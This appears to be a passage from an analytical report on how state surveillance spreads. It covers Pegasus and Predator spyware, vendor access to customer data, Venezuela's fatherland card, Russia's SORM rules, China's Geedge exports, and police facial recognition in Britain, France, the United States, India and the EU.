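In February 2026 prosecutors also charged two former heads of security services with neglecting their duties by allowing the system to be used without the required security accreditation, according to the National Prosecutor's Office's news page, *Aktualności Prokuratury Krajowej* (2026). Gazeta.pl's *Afera Pegasusa. Były komendant główny z zarzutami* reported that they charged a former national police chief in November. He too denies the charge.

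On 1 December 2026, as Poland's parliament debated the final report of its inquiry, prosecutors announced that nine people were suspects in three proceedings. Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*, reported this as nine people charged. The figure appears to be a running total, since six people were charged in February, June and November. According to Monroy (2026), in *Pegasus scandal in Poland*, prosecutors had questioned 236 witnesses and granted victim status to 44 people, and the parliamentary inquiry had sent them eleven further notifications of suspected crimes. Two days later Haberler's *Polonya'da Pegasus soruşturmasında Ziobro ve Swieczkowski'ye suçlama bekleniyor* (2026), a Turkish agency report, listed the people prosecutors were expected to charge next. They included the former justice minister Zbigniew Ziobro, who has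 moved to the United States, and Bogdan Święczkowski, a former national prosecutor and now the suspended president of the Constitutional Tribunal.

Tusk, whose government is bringing these cases, says he was a target himself, and his government is fighting PiS for control of the Constitutional Tribunal, so its account of who ordered what deserves some caution until courts have ruled. But Citizen Lab confirmed the attack on Giertych's phone in 2021, while PiS was still in power, so the evidence that somebody used Pegasus on the opposition doesn't depend on Tusk's government.

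### What the buyer did not control

The Polish investigation also described in unusual detail how the seller stays involved after a sale. Experts from Poland's Internal Security Agency examined the system, and prosecutors published the findings in October 2026. The server that infected phones remained under NSO's exclusive control, according to *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government* (Smalley, 2026). The Polish agency lacked passwords to many administrator accounts. The collected data travelled through servers abroad, and NSO updated the system remotely while surveillance continued.

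Prosecutors concluded that NSO had the technical means to reach the data, but they could not say whether it had looked at any particular case. Tusk went further in December, saying that the company had "full access" to the information. NSO did not respond to requests for comment on his remarks. It has long denied that its staff can see what customers collect, and in 2024 it said that only its clients operate the system. Amnesty's Elina Castillo Jiménez told Starks that NSO's internal documents show the company running the infrastructure that delivers the spyware and monitoring customers' systems.

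The technical finding matters more than the dispute about spying on Poland for understanding how surveillance spreads. A Pegasus customer seems to rent a service that stops working without the vendor, whereas a police force that buys cameras can keep using them even if the manufacturer disapproves. The vendor and the government that licenses it can therefore end an abuse at any time, as NSO's pause in Saudi Arabia showed. This weakens any claim that the seller's responsibility ended when the contract was signed.

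### Predator and the rest of Europe

Investigators have documented the use of spyware against opposition politicians, journalists or lawyers in Spain, Greece and Hungary, as well as in Poland. The European Parliament set up an inquiry in 2022. Its final report the next year identified suspected breaches of the law in several states and called for stronger oversight. Many MEPs had wanted a moratorium, but according to Monroy it was dropped under pressure from conservative parties. The report asked for no binding consequences for offending governments.

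The Greek scandal concerned Predator, spyware developed by Cytrox, a company in the Intellexa group. Disclosures in 2022 revealed that operators had used it against the journalist Thanasis Koukakis and targeted Nikos Androulakis, an opposition leader and member of the European Parliament. Feldstein and Kot list Armenia, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Indonesia, Madagascar, Serbia and Spain as other states where government-backed operators were probably using Predator. Like NSO's customers, this group includes both democracies and autocracies, and the two groups grew in the same years.

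Some people were targeted with both Pegasus and Predator. Citizen Lab found the two at the same time on the phone of Ayman Nour, an Egyptian opposition politician. The companies that sold them were competitors, so if one had failed, a customer who wanted to watch Nour could still have bought from the other.

In December 2025 Amnesty published findings from leaked Intellexa material, which suggest that the company kept the ability to connect remotely to the systems of customers who had used Predator. Intellexa, like NSO, had said that only its customers could access the data they collected. Together with the Polish findings, the leaks suggest that close vendor involvement is normal in the spyware business and not limited to one contract, though they do not prove that Intellexa staff routinely read the data.

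### Did democracies pay for what autocracies bought?

Two accounts fit the history so far. In the first, democratic governments were early customers that paid well, their money funded the improvement of rough tools into excellent ones, and autocracies then bought the improved tools. In the second, governments of all kinds bought at the same time from companies that happened to be in democracies. Only the first account would support the claim that adoption by democracies speeds adoption by autocracies.

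The known dates favour the explanation that autocracies sought spyware independently rather than following democracies. Hacking Team's product was reaching Turkmenistan, Pakistan and Bangladesh by about 2012, five years before Poland bought Pegasus. Mexico, which had an elected government, was also an early market, and some of the intermediaries that sold Pegasus there had been in business since at least 2011. As the older companies collapsed, governments moved from FinFisher and Hacking Team to NSO, Cytrox and Candiru, according to Feldstein and Kot. Autocracies therefore already wanted spyware before the most capable products arrived, and nobody has shown that they waited for democracies to buy it first.

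Democracies and autocracies that buy the same spyware could be helping to keep it available to each other, because much of a vendor's cost is fixed. The vendor has to keep finding new flaws as phone makers repair old ones, however many customers it has. Suppose this costs $60 million a year, and ten democracies and ten autocracies pay $4 million each. The vendor takes in $80 million and makes a profit. If the democracies left, the remaining $40 million would not cover the cost, and the vendor would have to charge each autocracy $6 million or shut down. In that case, Polish and Saudi purchases of Pegasus would each help keep it affordable for the other country. If the fixed cost were only $30 million, the autocracies' payments would cover it, and the product would exist without the democracies' money.

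No vendor publishes the figures needed to settle whether sales to democracies helped vendors improve spyware and then sell it to autocracies. A proper test would need the start date, price and renewals of each contract, the vendor's yearly income from each customer, its spending on research and on buying software flaws, and the dates its products improved. A researcher could then check whether vendors that earned more from democracies in one year had better products the next, and whether new autocratic customers followed. Existing sources contain some of this data.

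| Source | What it contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie inventory | Governments and suppliers, 2011–2023 | A full record of contract dates and prices |
| Hacking Team files | Invoices and emails | Other vendors, and anything after 2015 |
| Mexican government documents | Contracts with intermediaries | Honest descriptions of the product |
| Polish investigation | One payment and the years of use | NSO's income from other customers |
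| Atlantic Council map | Vendors, suppliers and investors, 1992–2024 | Customers |

The size of the spyware market is uncertain. Feldstein and Kot put global sales at more than $12 billion, but the Atlantic Council found that this widely repeated figure does not seem to have a rigorous source. The most promising evidence on who paid for spyware is in the leaked Hacking Team files. The company's products were in use in 41 countries at its height in 2015, and the leak included customer invoices, so it should be possible to work out how much of its income came from democracies and whether democracies paid before autocracies did.

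## Copying other governments' methods and laws

Emulation means copying a government seen as a model or a peer, so it requires one government to pay attention to another. The copying government adopts an idea, a way of organising an agency or a piece of legal text, with or without the equipment. A ministry can copy a neighbour's interception law and enforce it with German equipment, for example. Governments can also buy the same product without paying attention to one another, as many spyware customers may have done. A ministry that buys a Chinese camera network and runs it exactly as it ran its old one has copied no methods.

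### A standard of proof

Governments rarely admit to copying methods of control, and their critics are quick to allege it, so this section grades the evidence by set standards. Evidence is strong if an official or a draft law names the foreign model, or if the new rules repeat its distinctive wording. It is moderate if officials studied the model and then built something similar. It is weak if it shows only contact, such as a seminar, or only a resemblance.

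Even strong evidence may show only that a government copied another state's method. A ruler who was going to monitor opponents anyway might still do this. It is much harder to show that the foreign example made the monitoring more likely.

### Venezuela's fatherland card

In April 2008 President Hugo Chávez sent Justice Ministry officials to Shenzhen to learn how China's national identity card programme worked, according to a member of the delegation quoted in iTnews' *Special Report*, a republished Reuters investigation. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Venezuela* (2018) reports that the officials learnt China was developing a system based on smart cards when they visited the headquarters of ZTE, the company that later built Zambia's camera network. One reason for the trip was that millions of Venezuelans lacked the documents they needed to vote or open a bank account, according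 to the technology site Packt Hub's summary of the investigation.

One of the visitors, Anthony Daquin, told Reuters that he was first amazed by the Chinese system, then afraid of what his own government would do with it. He said he raised his concerns the next year, and that intelligence agents then detained and beat him. The government did not comment. Daquin is the main witness to what the delegation wanted, and he has good reason to think badly of the officials he accuses.

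The project then made little progress. In 2017 Venezuela hired ZTE to build a database of citizens' personal information and a mobile payment system for a new smart card, the *carnet de la patria* (fatherland card). The work was part of a $70 million national security effort, according to Privacy International's *Venezuela hires Chinese telco ZTE to implement ID database*.

The card and the online platform behind it, called Patria, are now the main route to subsidies and welfare. *Watch the Watchers* (Azpúrua and Puyosa, 2026) reports that users must keep their details current and answer surveys about their income and consumption to stay eligible. They also register relatives, and the platform records who they send money to and who they lend a car to. Administrators can therefore map the connections of people who have never signed up. The web domain belongs to the ruling party, not a state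 agency.

On election days, party staff at kiosks near the polling stations scan voters' cards. The party then telephones welfare recipients who have not yet voted. Voters may receive a bonus, and people who abstain may lose benefits. The scan cannot show how anyone voted, but some people believe it can, which adds to the pressure.

This is moderate evidence of copying, because Venezuelan officials studied the Chinese system and then hired a company they had visited to build one with the same core, a smart card tied to a central database. The nine-year gap weakens the link, since much else happened in Venezuela in between, including an economic collapse that made millions of people dependent on state food. The election kiosks also cannot have been copied from China, which has no competitive national elections.

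Other parts of Venezuela's system also have local origins. VenApp, an app through which people can report protesters to the authorities, runs on a commercial platform from a company based in Panama. The idea of having citizens report the government's opponents is at least as old as the Shenzhen visit. In 2008 the government passed a law obliging citizens to inform on its critics to the intelligence services, but repealed it within two weeks after a public outcry. Azpúrua and Puyosa found the Patria platform still running under Delcy Rodríguez after American forces removed Nicolás Maduro, the president who launched it, in January 2026.

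### Russia's interception rules

SORM, the Russian abbreviation for "system for operative investigative activities", refers both to a set of rules and to the monitoring equipment that the rules oblige telecommunications companies to install on their own premises. Neither depends on AI. The equipment sends the intelligence agency phone numbers, device identifiers, locations, names, email addresses and IP addresses, according to the journalist Robert Lemos. In most of western Europe, an agency presents an order to the phone company, whose staff then do the tapping. Under SORM, the agency connects directly, and the company need not know whom the agency is watching. Vodafone disclosed in 2014 that agencies in a small number of the countries where it operated also had direct access.

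Several former Soviet republics, including Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, have written duties similar to Russia's into their own rules, and officials there commonly call the equipment by its Russian name, SORM. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) found that the governments of those three countries, Uzbekistan, Cuba and Nicaragua had bought from Russian SORM suppliers.

Purchases of SORM equipment are good evidence that the technology spread through sales, but they cannot prove that a government copied Russia's law. Recorded Future gives companies a list of signs that a country may use SORM, including legislation like Russia's, and warns that none is conclusive. It would be circular to treat a country's law as evidence that it has SORM equipment, and then treat that equipment as evidence that it copied the law.

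Central Asian states could follow the Russian method without depending on Russian equipment. In 2014 Asia-Plus, a news agency in Tajikistan, reported on a year-long Privacy International investigation, which found that firms based in the United States, Britain, Germany and Israel were supplying the region with spyware and technical help. Copying of this kind would not appear in a record of Russian sales.

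A shared past could also explain the resemblance between these states. Their security services all descend from the KGB. After 1991, most of them joined the Commonwealth of Independent States, which drafts model laws for its members, including one on covert police operations. Similar laws may come from these models. There is moderate evidence that Russian practice shaped how the former Soviet states as a group intercept communications, but for Cuba and Nicaragua there is evidence only of a purchase.

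In 2026 Russia expanded the data that SORM can search to include passport and tax numbers, usernames, web domains, corporate records and geographic coordinates, according to The Record. The change allows a better test of whether other states copy Russia's methods. The new list was drawn up long after the KGB was dissolved, so if Kazakhstan or Belarus adopts the same categories in the next few years, their shared Soviet past will be a poor explanation.

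According to Odessa Journal, Belarus's communications minister accused Google of interference after the January 2025 presidential election and announced a regulator modelled on Roskomnadzor, the Russian body that orders websites blocked. If the minister named Roskomnadzor as the model himself, that would be strong evidence of copying. But the account comes from the intelligence service of Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. The minister's original statement would show whether he made the comparison.

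### Seminars in China

China trains many foreign officials, and its state media publicise the attendance. In July 2025 a course run jointly with a centre of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, drew officials and business people from 26 countries and regions, according to China Daily (2025). It covered data governance, cross-border data flows and digital trade. A few weeks later 25 officials from Cambodia's information ministry spent 14 days in Beijing studying media management, digital communication and artificial intelligence, according to the Cambodian state news agency AKP (*Cambodian Delegation Successfully Concludes Media Capacity Building Training in China*, 2025). The organiser of another seminar, on data security, has had about 700 participants in its past courses, according to the seminar's prospectus, which begins with Xi Jinping's idea of a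 "shared future in cyberspace".

These figures show only that officials attended, not whether they came home with plans for new laws. The advertised subjects are also closer to managing the press and regulating data than to tracking people with cameras.

Freedom House's 2018 report on internet freedom linked Chinese seminars to laws passed in other countries. It found that 36 of the 65 countries it assessed had sent people to Chinese seminars on media or information management. Vietnamese officials attended one in April 2017, and in 2018 Vietnam passed a cybersecurity law that closely resembled China's, which had recently taken effect. The report also noted that restrictive media and cybercrime laws in Uganda and Tanzania followed growing Chinese activity there.

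Even if the seminars had no effect, about 55 per cent of the countries that passed such laws would have sent someone, because 55 per cent of all the countries did. A proper test would compare laws before and after the seminars, both in countries that attended and in similar countries that did not. Uganda's interception law, for example, dates from 2010.

Vietnam offers moderate evidence of copying, stronger than the other cases, because its officials attended Chinese seminars before it passed a 2018 law that closely followed China's. But one feature the two laws share, a requirement to keep certain data inside the country, had a Vietnamese precedent. A 2013 decree already required social networks and news sites to keep at least one server in Vietnam for inspection. Comparing the 2018 law clause by clause with that decree and the Chinese law would show how much of it was new to Vietnam.

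### The Geedge leak

In September 2025 hackers published more than 100,000 internal documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company. One of its founders was Fang Binxing, the engineer known as the father of the Great Firewall, China's system for filtering its citizens' internet traffic. The files include source code, project records and the settings used for individual clients. Researchers at InterSecLab found contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, and with a fifth country they could not identify.

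The product inspects internet traffic, slows or blocks chosen services, detects tools for getting around censorship and can cut off the internet in a selected area. In Myanmar it reportedly monitors up to 81 million connections at once, according to the Georgetown Security Studies Review. It is beyond reasonable doubt that each sale took place. It is difficult to say whether the buyers were also copying China, because they received the equipment and the method together.

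Pakistan probably changed its supplier more than its method. It already had a system for monitoring web traffic from the Canadian firm Sandvine, and Geedge replaced it after Sandvine left in 2023, apparently reusing the old hardware, according to notes on the leak compiled by Lantern, a collection of research on censorship. Traffic inspection can hardly have been new to Pakistan, although, according to the same notes, Geedge gave its clients abilities they had not had before. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, observes that all of Geedge's foreign clients had long records of surveillance and censorship.

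Geedge staff in China manage clients' systems remotely once the equipment is running, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). New functions that the company has tested inside China can reach foreign clients through software updates. A censor in Ethiopia might therefore start using a technique from Xinjiang because an update added it, without anyone in the government having decided to imitate China. This kind of spread through a supplier fits neither simple purchase nor emulation very well.

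The Jamestown Foundation goes further and argues that governments that adopt the system also come to share Beijing's idea of normal internet governance. Company files are poor evidence of what officials in Myanmar consider normal, and the officials' speeches and laws would be better.

Global Voices reports that Geedge also shared data about its clients' internet users with students at MesaLab, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and ran test projects in Xinjiang, Fujian and Jiangsu to improve its products. Experience gained in Pakistan may therefore have helped censors in China as well.

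The project records might allow researchers to tell whether a function spread through sale or copying. A client's written request for a function because China had it would be strong evidence of copying. If the company proposed the function and the client accepted, the seller caused the adoption.

### Copying among democracies

Police forces in democracies regularly learn from one another, especially when preparing for major sporting events. Since 2012, Interpol's Project Stadia has collected host countries' experience for later hosts to use. Several dozen countries sent officers to help at the 2024 Paris Olympics. These exchanges do not prove copying any more than the seminars in China do, because there is rarely a document showing what an officer changed after going home.

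Events also give governments an occasion to introduce new powers, which can outlast the events themselves. South Wales Police, for example, began using live facial recognition at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff. The best-documented case is a French law passed in May 2023 for the Paris Games, which allowed police and transport operators to test software that analyses camera images and flags incidents such as an abandoned bag or a surge in a crowd. It did not permit facial recognition. France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, accepted the measure in its *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), with reservations about how the authorities should interpret it.

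The trial was due to end in March 2025. Lawmakers first tried to extend it by amending a transport security bill, but the court struck out the amendment in April 2025 because it was not even indirectly related to the bill, according to a legal submission by the French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025). Parliament then extended the trial to the end of 2027 in a law for the 2030 Winter Games. A rapporteur told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, that the extension would not cover the Games.

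In July 2026 Parliament passed a public-order law known as RIPOST (RTL, *Rodéos, protoxyde d'azote, amende pour consommation de stupéfiants*, 2026). According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), the law extends the trial to 2030 and widens it. The software was originally meant for particular events, such as football matches and concerts. Police can now also use it around buildings and public places especially exposed to terrorism or serious violence, for up to three months at a time, with no limit on renewals. La Quadrature du Net, which campaigns against the technology, calls this a strategy of small steps. Successive laws have expanded the technology's use gradually, whether or not anyone planned it.

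The French extended the trial even though the official evaluation committee doubted that the software was effective or useful. The extension looks more like habit, or a wish to keep a power once Parliament had granted it, than a sign that they had learnt the trial worked.

So far France has only reused its own law, which is not diffusion between states. But one amendment submitted to the Assemblée nationale shows what strong evidence of copying looks like. It would have regulated similar software in shops, and its explanatory note says that it follows "the model" of the trial in the Olympic law. A joint committee of the two houses later kept a provision on shop cameras out of the RIPOST law. A foreign bill with such a note would be just as easy to recognise, but none based on the French law has yet come to light.

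There is strong evidence that Russian lawmakers copied parts of a German law. In June 2017 the German parliament passed a law requiring social networks with more than 2 million users in Germany to delete obviously illegal posts within 24 hours. The next month, members of Russia's ruling party introduced a bill with the same user threshold and deadline, and cited the German law in support of it. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, called the bill a copy-and-paste job. However, both texts concern what people may post, not how the state watches them.

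### The case against an exported model

Sceptics argue that autocrats devise or seek out methods of control for their own reasons, and that talk of China exporting its model exaggerates Beijing's aims. Xi Jinping said in December 2017 that China would neither export its model nor ask other countries to copy it. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argued in 2019 that Beijing mainly wants a world safe for its own form of government, which does not require other countries to adopt it. Greitens likewise traces much of the demand for Chinese platforms to local problems such as violent crime.

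Xi's assurance is weak evidence on its own, and about six weeks earlier he had offered China's path as a new option for developing countries. The courses for foreign officials also show that China teaches its ideas about governing the internet, but that is far from a plan to install a system abroad. The Georgetown Security Studies Review acknowledges that before the Geedge leak, the evidence that China aimed to export its model was circumstantial or uncertain. The leak proves that a company close to a state laboratory sold the tools, but the motive could equally have been commercial.

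A government can be copied without wanting to be, so the argument about intent matters less to emulation than it seems to. Germany did not set out to help the Russian parliament, and in Venezuela's case the initiative came from Chávez, who sent a delegation to Shenzhen.

Governments' domestic motives are a stronger objection to the claim that they copy one another. Venezuela's leaders wanted to register the poor, and later to control them, and had tried to recruit informers by law before they had any Chinese database. Their card is still an example of borrowing a method, although Venezuela devised the election kiosks itself. SORM is likewise evidence only of a borrowed method in the former Soviet states, whose security services tapped telephones long before 1991. Vietnam is only partial evidence of copying because of its 2013 decree. The seminars as a whole are not evidence of copying, since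 nobody has compared the countries that attended with those that stayed away.

Geedge's clients were already censors, and the leak is better evidence that they bought a method than that they wanted to imitate one. The Russian bill is the best-documented case of copying. Its lawmakers took the threshold and the deadline from Germany, and very probably used Germany as a respectable precedent. But Russia had been blocking websites under a blacklist law since 2012, so the idea of controlling the internet did not come from Germany.

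## Whether use by democracies makes surveillance more acceptable elsewhere

In 2017, Russian legislators cited Germany's law on social networks, very probably because they wanted a respectable precedent. This is legitimization, and a government can benefit from it without buying the same equipment or writing the same rules. Campaigners against police cameras in democracies often warn of this effect, but their warning combines three claims that need different evidence.

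One claim is that other governments can cite democracies to defend their own surveillance. For example, a minister could justify scanning a crowd by saying that London does it too. Another is that vendors can name a well-regarded police force or agency as a customer to buyers, lenders and investors. The last is that the states most likely to object lose the standing or the will to do so once their own police use the technology.

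| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ready defence | Officials name a democracy's practice while a decision is still open, and a court, parliament or lender then gives way | Officials defend their systems on other grounds, and critics lose or win regardless |
| Reference customer | Bids name democratic customers, buyers ask about them, and sales to autocracies then rise | Vendors with no such customers sell just as well |
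| Weakened objectors | States that adopt a practice stop criticising or penalising others for it | Adopters object as often as they did before |

### How norms form and erode

The standard account of how states come to share a norm is Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's 1998 article *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*. In their account, campaigners first persuade a few governments to accept the norm. After a tipping point, which rarely comes before about a third of states have accepted the norm, others follow to protect their reputations. Eventually officials stop arguing about it. Some states matter more than others, so the number of adopters is only a rough guide to when the tipping point will come.

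By that rough guide, facial recognition had passed the threshold by 2019, when it was present in 36 per cent of countries, according to the Carnegie index. But the index shows only whether a country has the technology, and a police force can own facial recognition cameras in a country where most people, and perhaps the courts, still think it is wrong to use them.

Research on how norms erode gives a more specific prediction. In *Breaking the Ban?* (2019), Averell Schmidt and Sikkink studied what happened to the norm against torture after the United States tortured terrorism suspects and argued that this was lawful. They found no effect on worldwide human rights trends, but the American example did affect the behaviour of states that had helped with the programme, especially those without strong domestic legal protections.

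Most states had already signed a treaty against torture, but no treaty forbids police to scan faces in the street. Democracies that deploy face-scanning cameras may therefore be preventing a norm from forming, which is harder to detect than the breakdown of an existing one. Still, if the torture finding carries over, the legitimizing effect should appear among close partners with weak courts and barely show in a world average.

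### Britain's live facial recognition

Britain is the democracy a foreign minister could most easily cite. The Metropolitan Police first tested live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and has used it operationally since 2020, according to the local news site South East Londoner. In 2025 the force scanned more than 3.5 million faces and made 1,010 arrests, about three per 10,000 faces.

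The Metropolitan Police's published totals for arrests using live facial recognition differ mainly because they cover different periods. The force counted 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 and more than 1,400 since it began using the technology (*Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, 2025). It later reported a total of more than 2,100 arrests, with 12 false alerts in a year (*Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*).

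Eight of the 10 false alerts in the annual report involved black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. Chance alone would produce eight or more out of 10 about one time in 18 if half of them were black, but only about one time in 13,000 if a fifth were.

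Results also vary greatly from place to place. The Home Office credits fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and cites a 10.5 per cent fall in crime there from the previous year. It gives no figure for a similar area without cameras, so the fall may have had other causes. At some of London's busiest stations, the British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces and got one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology, but the figures come from the police.

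The use of facial recognition spread quickly in Britain in autumn 2026. The government spent £11 million to triple the number of camera vans in England and Wales. Police used the cameras at a Premier League match between Chelsea and Tottenham and planned to have them on Oxford Street by December, according to Anna Baydakova (2026) in *The global net*, a newsletter on surveillance. They also used them in Westminster and Croydon in a campaign against knife crime, according to Crow's Nest's *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (2026). In November, 100 Metropolitan officers began trying out handheld devices that check the faces of people they stop, according to Big Brother Watch (2026). The Home Office will reportedly use live cameras to find people who have overstayed visas, but EconoTimes' *UK Expands Facial Recognition Use in Immigration Enforcement* (2026) repeats this from another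 outlet, and it needs better confirmation.

No dedicated British law governs police use of facial recognition. A court found the Metropolitan Police's use lawful under existing rules, which the government itself calls a patchwork. On 4 November 2026 ministers promised a statute, a code of practice and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Under the planned law, police could use facial recognition only where they believed wanted people might be present. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) extends the framework to other public bodies.

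William Webster, who monitors police use of biometrics as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan. His *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) lists questions the plan leaves open, including how the law will define necessity and proportionality and whether the watchdog will have enough money. He had also seen forces use the cameras in different ways. By mid-November the government had not put the bill before Parliament. Scotland, by contrast, wants to settle the law before police start using the cameras, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026).

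For now, a foreign government can justify its own surveillance by citing Britain, which scanned millions of faces before it had a specific law, and a court that allowed it. If Parliament passes a strict statute, the British example will become more awkward to cite, because critics will be able to ask why their own country has no similar watchdog. Other legislatures could also copy the statute's text.

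### The United States and India

American federal agencies explain less about their use of surveillance. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which finds and deports people without legal status, signed a contract with Clearview AI in September 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which collects documents on American immigration policy. The project also summarises a January 2026 Washington Post investigation, which found that federal officers had scanned citizens' faces in real time and used surveillance tools to investigate networks of people protesting against ICE. YAC News' *ICE seeks 1,500 intelligence analysts for AI surveillance and biometric tracking* (2026) reported in December that the agency wanted 1,500 contract analysts for this kind of work.

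On the Mexican border, US Customs and Border Protection operates at least 350 towers whose software recognises people, animals and vehicles and follows them from one tower's range to the next. Baydakova, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that more than a million people live within view of the towers, most of them in Mexico. The government plans to spend $1 billion on 1,500 more. The towers do not need to identify the people they detect, so they are a precedent more for constant automated watching than for face matching.

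Indian police have gone further than either country in using facial recognition against protesters. According to Baydakova, citing the website Tech Policy Press, they identified people heading to demonstrations and arrested them before they arrived. In November 2026 India's Supreme Court formally asked for a response to a petition against facial recognition at protests, while Delhi police deployed a facial recognition van to scan crowds, as Crow's Nest's *Southampton police deploy facial recognition* (2026) noted. Polity rates India a democracy but V-Dem rates it an electoral autocracy, so other governments can cite its police as a democratic precedent only if their listeners accept that India is a democracy.

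### The European Union's ban and Hungary's law

The European Union's AI Act sets the clearest written limit. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its ban on police using live facial recognition in public places has applied since 2 February 2025. Police may still use the technology to find missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping and trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine terrorist threat, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance, though in an emergency police may start first if they request approval within 24 hours. Member states can use these exceptions only if their own law provides for them.

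Some ordinary British deployments would fall outside these exceptions. A van in Southampton led to four arrests in autumn 2026 for alleged offences including fraud, according to Crow's Nest, and fraud is not on the Act's list.

The EU AI Act's ban on police use of live facial recognition is narrow. Police may still run facial recognition on recorded images, which the Act classes as high-risk and subjects to safeguards. Those safeguards were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The Act also exempts national security. The ban covers police use inside the EU but not sales to police elsewhere, so a European company can export a system that police in its own country could rarely use.

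In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed the authorities to ban assemblies that broke a law restricting minors' access to depictions of homosexuality, and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Participants could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about $550). The target was the annual Pride march in Budapest, which went ahead in June with the mayor's backing. Organisers put the crowd at more than 100,000. Police said afterwards that they would not pursue people who had taken part.

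Identifying people live at a banned march in Hungary would have broken the EU's AI Act, because the penalty for attending is far below the four-year prison term the Act requires for identifying suspects this way. The Act's ban does not cover matching photographs afterwards, though critics argued that very fast matching should count as live. V-Dem has classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy for years, so its law on identifying marchers is poor evidence of what democracies do. But because Hungary is an EU member, a foreign government could still describe the law as European practice.

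### Paragon's respectable customers

Paragon has openly relied on the good reputation of its customers. Founded in 2019 by a group that included the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak, it presented itself as a spyware company with safeguards, unlike NSO. It told journalists that its product, Graphite, reached the messaging apps on a phone instead of taking over the whole device, according to Citizen Lab's *Paragon’s Spyware* (2025). That difference does little to protect a target who relies on encrypted messages.

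In early 2025 Paragon's executive chairman, John Fleming, said that the company licensed its technology to "a select group of global democracies", chiefly the United States and its allies, according to TechRadar's *Israeli spyware company confirms US government and friends are customers*. Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) traced servers to suspected customers in Australia, Canada, Cyprus, Denmark, Israel and Singapore. V-Dem classes Singapore as an electoral autocracy, which gives researchers reason to doubt Fleming's description.

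#### The Italian targets

Fleming was responding to WhatsApp's disclosure, days earlier, that attackers had used Graphite against about 90 of its users in various countries. Some later reports describe all 90 as journalists or members of civil society. Wyoming Public Media's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026), an NPR report, more carefully states that the 90 included such people.

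Access Now, a digital-rights group, says that Italian authorities targeted at least three journalists and two people from organisations that rescue refugees at sea. Examinations of phones confirm that somebody used Graphite on journalists and activists in Italy, but do not identify the customer. The Italian parliament's intelligence committee confirmed in June 2025 that the secret services had monitored sea-rescue activists with Graphite, and considered this lawful. It found no evidence that they had used it on Francesco Cancellato, a news site editor who had received one of WhatsApp's warnings. Nobody has publicly established who targeted the journalists.

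The two sides also disagree about how the contract ended. Paragon told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that it cut Italy off after the authorities declined its help in finding out whether the spyware had been used against a journalist. The committee said the Italian services suspended and then ended the contract themselves. If Paragon's version is right, a vendor enforced its rules against a democracy, though only after the targeting had become public.

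A newer Italian case probably does not involve Paragon's spyware. In November 2026 an examination found spyware on the phone of Giorgia Linardi, the Italian spokeswoman of the rescue group Sea-Watch. Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Sea-Watch, la portavoce Linardi spiata con spyware ai tempi di Draghi* (2026) counts seven intrusions in 2021, the first on the day before she met the interior minister, and files the story under the "Paragon case". But *„Der Angriff auf uns ist Teil eines Angriffs auf die Demokratie“* (Biselli, 2026) reports that the software was apparently different from that used in earlier known attacks on sea-rescue activists. Until someone identifies the product, the case is evidence that rescue groups in Italy are targets, but it is not evidence about Paragon.

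#### The American contract

In 2024 ICE signed a $2 million contract with Paragon's American subsidiary for an unspecified product. The Biden administration stopped the work in October, about a week after the news broke, to check whether the contract complied with a 2023 presidential order that restricts federal use of commercial spyware. The Trump administration allowed the work to resume on 30 August 2025. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project gives that as the date ICE signed the contract, but the other accounts agree that the administration revived the existing one.

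On 1 April 2026 Todd Lyons, then ICE's acting director, answered questions that members of Congress had asked about Graphite the previous October. He wrote that he had approved a tool to deal with foreign terrorist organisations' use of encrypted communications, particularly in fentanyl trafficking, and had certified that it complied with the 2023 order. NPR initially reported this as ICE's first indication that it was using Graphite (Michigan Public, *ICE acknowledges it is using powerful spyware*, 2026). Access Now went further, saying ICE had told Congress it had used Paragon's tools. Both reports went beyond the letter, because Lyons named no company or product, as NPR pointed out a month later.

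In May the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, said that the agency had not entered another contract with Paragon Solutions, Inc. This did not rule out a contract with Paragon's new owners. Federal records showed that the old contract had closed on 20 January, more than two months before Lyons wrote his letter. By 26 May the department was saying that ICE had no relationship with Paragon or the company that acquired it. It would not say whether agents could still access Paragon's tools through a third party, or whether they used another vendor.

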